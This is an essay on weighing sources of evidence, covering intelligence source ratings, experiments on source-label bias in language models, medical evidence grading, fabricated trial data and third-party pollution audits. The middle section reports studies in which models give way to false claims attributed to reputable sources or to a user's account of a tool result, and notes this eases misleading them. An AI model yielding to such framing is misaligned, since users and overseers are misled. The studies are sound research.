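The disadvantage of a merged number is that a reader can't separate how plausible the claim was from how reliable its source is. Suppose two reports each end up at 50%. The first makes a surprising claim that had a 20% chance of being true before the report, and its source's word multiplies the odds by four. The second makes a claim that already had a 50% chance, and it comes from a newcomer whose word doesn't change the odds. An investigator then finds that both sources were sending reports without regard to the truth. The first claim should fall to 20% and the second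 should stay at 50%, but an analyst who has only the merged numbers can't tell which one to lower.

The merged reports also need different follow-up before anyone is exposed. For the first, an analyst should look for another possible witness to the event, and for the second, it would help to find out who the newcomer is. A merged number can also lead to double counting. An analyst who receives an estimate of 80% from a famous agency may raise it to 90% because of the agency's reputation, although the agency's raters had already allowed for the quality of their source.

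Samet's proposal meets part of this objection, because it would keep an up-to-date record of each source's reliability for the people who manage intelligence collection. In *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), a rater starts with the credibility of the information and then adjusts it for the reliability of the source. A rater who writes down both steps can later undo the adjustment. Kelly and colleagues mention another proposal, by Icard, to replace the 36 codes with nine fully described categories. Each category pairs a type of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with a type of content (true, indeterminate or false). This separates liars from poor observers, who can both get an E under the Admiralty Code.

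A probability is likely the best thing to give a decision-maker, as long as it comes with the source's record and any confirming evidence. Letter and number ratings are a poor substitute for that information because they don't identify the other sources behind a rating of 1 or show whether those sources were independent.

### Errors in both directions

An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons factories. The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. CIA officers could not question Curveball until 2004,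 a year after the invasion of Iraq, and they concluded that he had made the story up.

Under the code, Curveball's reliability was close to F, because American agencies had so little to judge it by. His account could have received a fairly good number for credibility, because it was detailed and fitted what many analysts already thought Iraq was doing. Anyone who saw only an overall verdict of "probable" would not have known that it rested almost entirely on how plausible the story was. The hundred reports also all came from one person, so they were weaker evidence than their number suggested.

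In 1950, American intelligence officers in the Far East rejected true reports. General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, claimed to have 16 agents in North Korea through a liaison office in Seoul. According to a CIA article on that year's strategic mistakes, the office's own officers were suspicious of the agents' loyalty and reporting. The North invaded on 25 June. Earlier that month, according to an account of the failure published by Brookings, Willoughby had assured MacArthur that it would not, although the director of the CIA had raised alarms.

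That autumn, Willoughby's office refused to believe reports that thousands of Chinese soldiers were in North Korea. When Chinese soldiers were found among the prisoners, Willoughby dismissed them as a few experts or advisers. The Atlantic Council identifies five points in 1950 at which American officials misread the evidence. At one of them, officials misread a warning that the Chinese foreign minister relayed on 3 October, some weeks before Chinese forces launched a full assault.

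Doubts about the agents can't explain all of this. Prisoners don't need a good record as informants, because their presence is itself evidence. Willoughby discounted them because they did not fit the view that China would stay out of the war, the same reasonable mistake that Hume's prince made about frost. The credibility scale does little to prevent this mistake. An older NATO standard rated information "improbable" if it conflicted markedly with a target's established pattern of behaviour, as a surprise attack nearly always does.

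A rule of distrusting unproven sources would have helped with Curveball, but in Korea it would have given Willoughby another reason to ignore the agents. It would have been more useful to ask what evidence would differ if the report were false. Historians choose these cases because they ended badly, so the cases don't show how often analysts were right to ignore a doubtful agent or to believe a plausible defector.

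### The same text under different names

An experimenter can give a language model the same text thousands of times and change only the name of its source, which is hard to do with people. Early experiments used fake references. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues studied models that grade other models' answers and found that invented references could make these models favor an answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, cites their paper. The models Chen's team tested are long out of date, but later experiments have found that source labels still affect models' judgments.

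Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the statement had no named source. In the others the researchers attributed it to a particular model, an unnamed model, "a person", or a person from France, China or the United States.

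Without a named source, the models' average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of writer and rater. When the researchers attributed the statements to a person from China, agreement fell for all four models. Overall, it fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed, by about 6 percentage points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2, and less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

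DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The model's recorded reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so the statement was out of place. In effect, the model had stopped rating the argument and started rating whether the speaker ought to be making it.

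These were mostly statements of opinion, so there is no correct rating to compare the answers with. The experiment does show that a label can change a rating even when the text stays the same. The effect varied greatly between models and topics, and an average over all 24 topics would have hidden the worst cases.

People have good reason to give experts more weight than other sources, so a label such as "expert" can reasonably affect trust. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models deferred more to opinions attributed to human experts than to opinions attributed to other models. The researchers decided at random whether the supposed expert would agree with the correct answer, so the label didn't help identify that answer. The models had no way to discover this, because they saw only short summaries of opinions that no expert had written and didn't encounter the same source repeatedly,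 which would have let them learn its record. Deferring to the label may have been a sensible habit that the experiment was designed to defeat. Continuing to defer after the expert had been wrong ten times would be a more serious fault.

People may weigh sources less well than language models do. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to evaluate identical arguments, some of which contained logical fallacies. The arguments were attributed to a human, an AI system, or one with help from the other, or had no stated author. The labels affected people's judgements more than the models', and people tended to favour arguments they thought a human had written. Whether an argument is fallacious doesn't depend on who wrote it, so there was no good reason to use the label.

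Fact-checking falls between these cases. A fact-checking system should give more weight to a careful newspaper than to a site that invents stories, but it should also read what each of them published. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether a system uses the content of the evidence. The system receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's name and a reliability label. The researchers then swap the "high" and "low" labels without changing the texts or source names. The system always chooses its most probable output, so any change in its verdict must come from the labels.

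The labels come from a website that rates the media, a hand-made list of about 150 web domains, and rules based on endings such as .gov. They therefore rate publishers, and nobody has checked the particular article. A fact-checker that changes its verdict when the labels change may be using a publisher's reputation in place of the evidence. Some changes could still be reasonable if the texts conflict and nothing in them shows which is right. Even then, the researchers' prompt offers a better option, advising the system to search for more evidence before giving a verdict when the only evidence has a low rating.

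### "Reputable" and "verified"

None of these labels means that anyone checked the claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) comes closer to testing such a label, in experiments on why models give in to users who are wrong. The researchers presented the same false claim in several ways. Models changed their answers far more often when the researchers attributed the claim to a credible outside source than when they presented it as only the user's belief.

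In another comparison, either the model called a lookup tool that returned the false answer, or the user told the model that the tool had returned it. For most models, the user's report was nearly as persuasive as the lookup itself. A lookup is a simple kind of check, because a working tool would probably return something else if the claim were false. But a user's report is only their word that a check took place, and they could have misread the result or made it up.

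Believing a user's report of a search result may often be reasonable, since most users who report one have probably done a search. But it also makes it easier to mislead a model, because someone who wants to do so doesn't need to tamper with the search tool if describing what it supposedly found works nearly as well.

Ideally an experiment would test the effects of "reputable" and "verified" separately. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), which tests whether models hold on to correct answers under pressure, includes a prompt that combines them. It attributes misleading statements to a biography "published in the journal Nature and verified documents". If a model gives way, the reason could be the prestige of *Nature* or the description of the documents as verified. Another of its prompts sets "widely repeated claims" against "verified records", which contrasts verification with popularity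 rather than reputation.

None of these experiments varies the two labels separately. To do so, researchers would need four versions of the same text, attributed to either a reputable or an unknown source, with or without a statement that someone had verified it. If readers assume that reputable sources have checked their claims, adding the statement should make little difference when the source is reputable and a large difference when it is unknown. That pattern would not prove the readers wrong, because reputable sources may check more often. To test whether the readers were wrong, researchers would also have to vary how often each kind of source had actually checked its claims and see whether readers adjusted.

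Even then, anyone can write "verified." A more demanding version would describe the check in enough detail for a reader to notice flaws in it.

### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026, *Trust, but Don't Verify*) ran more than a million trials in which they gave language models a thread of workplace messages. In each thread, four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the trials most relevant here, one source disagreed with the other three. This dissenter gave only a number, a number with a suitable method and valid statistics, or a number with the same method and statistics that the method could not have produced.

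In the customer example, the dissenter had data on 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates a figure. If about 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, the interval should be roughly 3.5 points wide, so the reported one was nearly 60 times too narrow. The message contains all the information needed to calculate this.

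When Pradhan and Goley showed models the message on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. On the other two topics, most models caught an implausibly strong correlation in a public health example, but even the best model caught an impossible significance level in a marketing example only 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid message they saw, so a criticism was evidence of a real flaw only if it named the right one.

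In the thread, the same models gave the impossible statistics considerable weight. Pradhan and Goley measured the dissenter's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate equals the average of the other sources and 1 means it equals the dissenter's figure. The first two columns of scores below are for the ordinary prompt. The last two adjust those scores by the changes they reported when they gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for.

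| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Much of this influence came from the description of the method, and giving weight to a good method is reasonable. But valid statistics added more influence, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. The impossible statistics should have added nothing, and arguably should have cast doubt on the rest of the message.

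The dissenter gained almost no influence over the models when it used jargon from the wrong field. The models distinguished suitable methods from unsuitable ones, but they did not check whether a method fit the numbers it supposedly produced.

Sometimes a model identified the problem and still endorsed the source. In the customer example, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its recorded reasoning but endorsed the source in about half of those cases. Once it called the interval "suspicious" but settled on an estimate of 52–55%, much closer to the dissenter's 49% than to the others' figure of about 82%.

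Pradhan and Goley also looked for traces of the problem inside two of the models, Qwen and OLMo. They trained simple classifiers to tell valid statistics from impossible ones using the models' internal activity. When the model was given the message alone, the classifiers scored about 0.87 on average, even on a topic they had not been trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model was given the whole thread, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests that in most cases the models did not do the comparison at all, rather than detecting the flaw and ignoring it.

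The two settings differed in task as well as in number of sources. The models were asked for a statistical review in the first and an estimate in the second. A person who has to produce an estimate by the end of a meeting might skip the arithmetic too. Pradhan and Goley tested the effect of the prompt by adding instructions to the thread. A general instruction to think critically made almost no difference. An instruction to verify that the statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in every model, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones.

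They conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism", and the request to verify had roughly that effect on most of the models. The checklist results are more encouraging, since the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. For Opus 4.5 it grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and the plain request to verify had nearly the same effect on that model, but Opus also gave less weight to good evidence. In three of the smaller or open models, the checklist increased the influence of valid statistics, but in two of those it also increased the influence of impossible ones. Only someone who already knows which flaws to expect can supply such a checklist.

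## Medicine's evidence grades and what re-examined trials showed

Medical researchers have spent more than forty years compiling a checklist of that kind. It lists the ways a study's result about a treatment can be wrong, and reviewers work through it before deciding how much to trust the result. They usually apply it to the study's written report. More recently, some editors and researchers have looked at the patients' data behind the reports and found problems that the checklist doesn't cover.

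### From authority to method

In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which advised doctors on routine check-ups, sorted medical evidence into levels, with randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should differ only by treatment and luck. Under this ranking, a trial by unknown researchers counts for more than an eminent professor's view that a treatment works.

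A ranking by study design is crude, because researchers can run a randomised trial badly. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a more detailed system for people who write medical guidelines and systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question. Its users give one rating (high, moderate, low or very low) to all the evidence on a single outcome of a treatment, such as deaths. In 2025 some of its developers published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in *The BMJ*.

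Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Evidence from other studies that compare treatments starts with a low rating, because patients who receive a treatment often differ in other ways from those who don't. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

| Reason to lower the rating | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting doctors know which treatment the next patient would get |
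| Imprecision | A range of plausible effects so wide that it includes both sides of an important threshold |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ between studies without a good explanation |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question |
| Publication bias | Signs that someone withheld unfavourable results |

The last reason is that reviewers may never see some studies. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, of which 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A reader could have studied every published paper carefully and still formed far too favourable a view of the drugs.

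Reviewers can also raise a rating that started at low. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review that uses GRADE, lists the three traditional reasons for doing so: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and biases that would probably have hidden the effect rather than created it. Core GRADE keeps only the first two as reasons to raise a rating and treats the direction of a bias as a possible reason not to lower one.

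An effect counts as large if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk. For example, a review of observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues would raise that evidence from low to moderate. They are more cautious about raising evidence because an effect grows with the dose. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy smokers drank more coffee, and the smoking was the cause.

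### A worked rating

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, for patients with pneumonia. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients given the drugs (95% confidence interval: 52 fewer to 6 fewer). The studies were randomised trials, so the evidence starts with a rating of high.

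Reviewers must decide what they want to be certain about before they can judge imprecision. If they ask only whether the drugs prevent any deaths, the whole interval shows a benefit and the rating stays high. If they ask whether the drugs prevent enough deaths to matter, they must choose a threshold. A threshold of 10 per 1,000 lowers the rating to moderate because the interval includes smaller effects, while a threshold of 5 leaves it at high.

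If the reviewers find no other problems, those who chose a threshold of 10 would write that corticosteroids "likely" have an important benefit, and those who chose 5 would leave out "likely". The trials are the same in both cases, so a grade quoted without its threshold is incomplete.

Reviewers lower a rating further when the interval around the estimate is wider. In a comparison of reduced and standard doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the reduced dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Since that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, reviewers would lower the rating two levels, to low, and write that the reduced dose "may" save lives.

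The other judgements can change a conclusion too. In a review of how long pneumonia patients stayed in hospital, corticosteroids shortened the stay by one day in trials with a low risk of bias and by more than four days in trials with a high risk. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials. The system worked well here, because pooling all the trials would have exaggerated the benefit.

Much still depends on the reviewer, because some teams classify a study as high-risk after one serious weakness and others only after three. Guyatt and colleagues think a threshold of one or two is reasonable and a higher one questionable, but they concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. They ask reviewers to state their thresholds so that readers can see where they disagree.

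*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter to *The BMJ*, complains that people often use GRADE to make flawed studies seem credible. The letter gives no figures, but the danger is plausible, since "high certainty" sounds like a verdict on the treatment and few readers will look up the judgements behind it. The letter also objects to treating guidelines as rules, because the final decision belongs to the patient. GRADE's users could accept that, since a patient who knows the evidence is weak can still reasonably choose the treatment.

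### What experts saw and what they concluded

Evidence hierarchies that rank expert opinion lowest still treat it as a kind of evidence. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that this is a mistake. A surgeon's report of operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is evidence, while the surgeon's claim that the operation is effective is an opinion. The opinion may be based on those 100 patients, but a guideline panel that hears only the opinion can't tell whether it is.

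The difference matters because the 100 patients are weak support for the conclusion. A reader can't tell from the surgeon's report how many would have died without the operation, how long the surgeon followed them, or whether the surgeon has forgotten some. A colleague can raise these doubts about the report. If the surgeon offers only an opinion, the panel can ask little except whether the surgeon is any good, so it is back to judging the speaker.

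Schünemann and colleagues don't want panels to ignore experts. Some rare diseases have hardly been studied, and a clinician's cases may be the best evidence available. When they helped write a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare clotting disorder, they gave experts a structured form that asked how many patients they had seen and how well various treatments had worked. They combined the answers, treated them like a published series of cases, and rated the certainty as very low. The panel could then see the evidence behind the experts' advice, which covered far more cases than individual clinicians had been relying on to treat patients.

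On this view, patients count as experts, and so does anyone with relevant local knowledge. At a World Health Organization meeting on treating precancerous changes of the cervix, the panel had evidence suggesting that nurses achieved better results than doctors. It then emerged that in some countries junior doctors earned less than nurses, so insisting on nurses might leave some women untreated. The panel members wrote down what they knew about salaries, and everyone worked from the same information.

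Clinicians have some grounds for resisting the low rank of their experience. Guyatt and colleagues themselves list treatments whose benefits were so obvious that nobody thought they needed a formal study, including insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock. A doctor who had watched patients die before insulin and recover after it had excellent evidence, because almost every untreated patient had done badly, and the doctor could report that on a form. Most treatments have smaller effects, and no doctor's memory is good enough to distinguish those effects from chance.

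Collecting and appraising experts' cases also takes time, and Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that a neat summary could make weak observations look stronger than they are. They expect the appraisal to prevent this, but had tried the forms on only a few guidelines when they wrote.

Guideline writers often use the label "expert opinion" without explaining it. Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues (2017), in *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*, examined 69 guidelines containing 2,390 recommendations. The guideline writers labelled 907 of them (38%) as expert opinion and gave no reason for the label in 91% of cases. Ponce and colleagues had searched for guidelines that used the term, so the share of recommendations labelled this way is probably lower across all guidelines.

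None of the 907 recommendations with this label was explicitly described as resting only on the panel members' experience. For most, the panels had taken studies of a different question and applied them to their own, and about half of those studies were randomised trials. The panels hid this indirect evidence behind their authority. Conflation usually makes a claim look better tested than it is, but here readers may have thought the recommendations had less support than they did.

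### Data that the authors had not seen

GRADE's users assume that a study happened as reported. They give a trial credit for reporting that a computer produced the random order, that a pharmacist kept it hidden and that few patients dropped out, although someone who invented the patients could report the same things.

In June 2020 two leading medical journals retracted two papers on COVID-19 within an hour of each other. The papers shared authors and used confidential patient records from a company called Surgisphere. When others questioned the work, all but one of the authors were unable to obtain the records, and they wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, calls this illogical, presumably because people who couldn't see the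 data were never able to vouch for them. Reviewers using GRADE would have initially rated the evidence from these studies as low certainty, but only because the studies weren't randomised trials.

Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, had become worried about false data in submissions. Between February 2017 and March 2020, Carlisle analysed 526 randomised trials sent to the journal. For 153 of them, the researchers supplied individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. A published paper usually gives only averages and similar summaries.

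Carlisle counted data as false if they included impossible values, wrong calculations, blocks copied within the spreadsheet, or figures and tables copied from other papers. This definition covers honest errors as well as fraud. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its problems were bad enough that the paper would have deserved retraction.

| | With individual patient data (153 trials) | Without (373 trials) |
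|---|---|---|
| False data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

A spreadsheet offers many more chances to catch a fabricator. Carlisle coloured cells by value, looked for repeated sequences, examined the final digits of numbers and sorted the rows in different ways. In one trial's spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, Carlisle found copied blocks only after sorting the participants by age, height and weight. *Anaesthesia* had already published that trial, which Carlisle had edited through five revisions without seeing the data.

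A flaw is easy to miss even with the spreadsheet. Carlisle overlooked repeated sequences in another trial until the paper's fourth revision, when its authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers.

A paper's summary statistics occasionally reveal fabrication. One submission reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the counts were independent, that would happen about once in four billion trials. Carlisle also tested whether the groups' starting characteristics, such as average age and height, were more alike or more different than chance would produce, but 61 of the 73 trials with false data passed this test.

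### How much the selection explains

The two groups of trials behind the gap between 44% and 2% were not alike. The editorial *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020) calls the 153 trials a "biased, select sample". Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for patient data only when something looked wrong, such as copied text, incredible results or an author with a history of false data. After that, the journal asked for data as soon as a trial arrived from any of seven countries that submitted many papers: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for data from every trial it had provisionally accepted.

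Picking out suspicious papers explains little of the 44% rate of false data. Only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets date from the earlier period, and eight of those contained false data. Of the 137 later spreadsheets, 59 (43%) contained false data.

The choice of countries matters more. Among the later trials with spreadsheets, Carlisle classed 34 of the 108 from the seven countries as zombies, but only one of the 29 from elsewhere. Some of those 29 had already passed peer review, so they may have been better than average. Even so, these results don't justify assuming that a quarter of all medical trials are fatally flawed.

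Carlisle's figures by country also allow a fairer comparison than the one between 44% and 2%. Before the journal changed its policy, it received 184 trials from the seven countries, and Carlisle identified eight zombies among them. Afterwards it received 126, and Carlisle identified 34. The rate rose from 4% to 27% in the same countries, so the choice of countries can't explain the increase. The trials might have become much worse within a year or two, or Carlisle might have become much harsher, but the most likely explanation is that Carlisle could now see the data.

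We can't entirely rule out that Carlisle was too harsh. Carlisle judged the trials alone, knew where they came from, and was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie trial before. Carlisle defends this as sensible use of prior evidence, but admits it might have magnified a bias against China and Egypt. Ioannidis points out that no second person rated the trials, so we don't know how often another editor would have agreed.

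Ioannidis applied the seven countries' rates to all the trials they had registered with the World Health Organization and estimated that almost 90,000 were false, including some 50,000 zombies. Allowing for unregistered trials, he estimated that there were between 100,000 and 200,000 zombies. These totals are little more than guesses, because they assume that submissions to one anaesthesia journal are representative of all trials in a country, and the Egyptian rate comes from only seven trials, all with false data. Ioannidis argues more convincingly that the trials that passed could include fabrications, since Carlisle caught people who had pasted blocks of numbers down a column and would have missed a more skilful fabricator.

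Journals still published 24 of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data. Three appeared in *Anaesthesia* itself, which had first helped the researchers correct what seemed to be honest mistakes in two of them, and the rest appeared in other journals. Fifteen of the 24 were zombies. Editors generally keep their reasons for rejecting a paper confidential, and universities were often slow or unwilling to investigate, so the next journal had no way to know that someone had already checked the trial and found false data.

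### What the risk-of-bias tool made of them

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from the last year of Carlisle's series. Their study shows what results other methods would have given for the same papers, but it doesn't test whether Carlisle was right, because they kept the original verdicts. The journal's investigation had raised concerns about 62 trials, and 35 of those were bad enough to deserve retraction. Patient data were available for all 35.

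One author then applied RoB 2, a standard tool for assessing risk of bias, to the 62 trials without knowing which were the worst.

| Risk of bias | Worst trials (35) | Less serious concerns (27) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 (34%) | 12 (44%) |
| Some concerns | 21 (60%) | 15 (56%) |
| Low | 2 (6%) | 0 |

The tool rated the worst trials slightly better than the merely questionable ones. The numbers are so small that this difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the tool's ratings would identify an invented trial. Bramley and colleagues didn't rate the trials that had raised no concerns, so the tool might still distinguish those from the rest.

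Registration was no better as a signal. Researchers are supposed to record a trial's plan in a public registry before they start, so that they can't quietly change what they measure. Of the 35 worst trials, 33 (94%) were registered, compared with 93% of the others. Each of the 35 took place at a single hospital or other centre, and they had slightly fewer authors on average, but plenty of sound trials shared these traits.

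The risk-of-bias tool was built to find honest trials with weak methods. It can still do that, but only if the paper describes the methods truthfully.

### Checking published trials without the data

People who write systematic reviews rarely have the patients' data, and they may be reading trials from decades ago. The INSPECT-SR project set out to build a tool to help them spot untrustworthy trials from the published record. Its members collected possible checks from earlier research and experts, then tried 72 of them on 95 randomised trials in 50 medical reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for its rigour. Since 2021 Cochrane's policy has been to keep potentially problematic trials out of its reviews, but it had not recommended a method for finding them.

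After working through the list, assessors rated their concerns about each trial's authenticity. They had no concerns about 60 trials (64%), some concerns about 24 (25%) and serious concerns about six (6%). Only two of the 30 trials that raised concerns had a retraction or published warning.

These are opinions about whether a trial looks authentic, and nobody established which trials were false. The 32% total therefore can't be compared with Carlisle's 44%, which required finding particular false data. Some of the worries were probably unfounded. Assessors were told to use a statistical test that gives too many false alarms when measurements are unevenly spread, and 28% of the trials failed or possibly failed it. Published figures are also rounded, so an assessor who repeats a correct calculation may get a different answer. In nearly half of the reviews, the assessor had little or no familiarity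 with the medical topic.

Trials most often failed checks because their data weren't public (81%) or because the paper didn't say what each author had contributed (69%), but an honest trial could easily fail both. Assessors' overall concerns were instead associated with implausible-seeming results or starting characteristics, contradictions between text and tables, and claims to have recruited more patients than the local population was likely to supply. One would expect these problems to be more common in invented trials than in real ones.

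For most kinds of bias, the researchers found no association between the assessors' concerns and the reviews' existing ratings. The one exception was concealing the order of treatments, where the association was the opposite of what one would expect. Assessors had concerns more often about trials that the reviews had rated as low or unclear risk than about those rated high. The researchers also found no clear relationship between concerns and the GRADE rating, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

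When the researchers removed every trial that had raised concerns, 11 of the 50 meta-analyses had no trials left, partly because the meta-analyses were small. To keep the work manageable, the researchers had chosen only those with five trials or fewer, and more than half contained just one trial. None of the other 39 changed in statistical significance, although their estimates became less precise.

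Assessing a trial with the full list took more than three hours in 42% of cases, which is too long for routine use. The project planned to shorten the list through an expert survey and a series of meetings, test a draft, and finish the tool in early 2025. Its members recommend using the tool before assessing risk of bias or applying GRADE, because there is little point in grading the methods of a trial that may not have taken place. They have also obtained funding for a companion tool for cases where patient data are available.

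### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, searched for systematic reviews that had included results from any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They found 847 such reviews, which had used 312 of the trials, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. In April 2025 they still described INSPECT-SR as an ongoing project.

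Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, after adjustment for trials that appeared in several analyses, so a treatment that had seemed better now seemed worse, or the reverse. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and both direction and significance changed in 3.9%. The estimated effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance, so a review that includes a retracted trial often reaches the same conclusion without it.

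These percentages may overstate the damage done by false data, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result, and Xu and colleagues didn't try removing sound trials for comparison. They did separate trials retracted because of problems with the data from those retracted for other reasons, and the results changed about equally often: direction in 8.5% and 8.0% of analyses, significance in 15.7% and 16.0%. Much of the change may therefore come from having fewer trials. The study provides better evidence of how widely retracted trials are used in meta-analyses than of how much they distort the results.

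Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, and a search for retractions might have caught it. The rest came out before there was any retraction notice to find. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication.

Xu and colleagues also found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on 68 of the most seriously affected reviews. Their examples include guidelines that used an affected result and guidelines that cited a review without using the affected result. A 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery, which Carlisle co-wrote, found that patients were more likely to feel sick on droperidol than on granisetron, but the difference disappeared without the retracted trials. An American guideline from 2014 cited the review but didn't use that comparison.

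The same guideline did call the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established" and referred to the large amount of data in meta-analyses. The 2006 review had combined eight trials comparing dizziness on droperidol with dizziness on a placebo. All eight have been retracted, so no evidence from that comparison remains. The drugs may still be safe, since the guideline's statement also covered other drugs and side effects.

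A Canadian guideline from 2019 advised against offering a group of fertility drugs on their own to couples with unexplained infertility, because they were no better than an older drug, clomiphene. It marked this advice "Level 1A", a label usually reserved for evidence from randomised trials. One of the reviews behind the advice had compared letrozole, a drug from that group, with clomiphene by counting the large follicles that patients' ovaries produced. The review's four trials together showed no clear difference, but one of them has been retracted, and letrozole comes out slightly ahead when that trial is excluded. The advice may still be right, because more follicles don't necessarily mean more babies, but readers couldn't tell from the label that this part of the evidence depended on a retracted trial.

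### Asking for the spreadsheet

Journals could catch some false trials earlier by asking for the data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that *Anaesthesia* emailed requests for patient data from 68 trials it was considering between June 2023 and February 2024. The journal received data from 59 of them (87%), although most of those papers had said nothing about making it available. Authors have much more reason to cooperate with a journal that might publish them than to answer a stranger's request after publication.

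Examining the data takes skill and time. Carlisle told Ioannidis that each spreadsheet took about three hours on average, and one took more than a day. That is little time compared with the months or years that a trial takes, but most journals have few staff, and Bramley didn't have the resources to test whether the 59 spreadsheets reproduced the results in the submitted manuscripts.

Even so, the request alone prompted six of the 68 trial teams to report mistakes they had found in their own papers and wanted to correct. Another team sent no data and withdrew its paper.

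## Third-party audits and certificates tested against the facts

Carlisle found far more false trials when the patients' data were available to the journal. Nobody collects comparable data for most audits and certificates, so it's hard to know how often they are right. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists had engineers remeasure factories' pollution soon after licensed auditors reported on it. In France, investigators and courts worked out what a manufacturer was putting in its breast implants while a certifier was approving its procedures. The auditors and the certifier were third parties, but the manufacturers chose and paid them.

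### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its waste water and smoke. As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and to renew their certification every two years. It also barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

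Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area studied, cost about $800. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred from this gap that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements.

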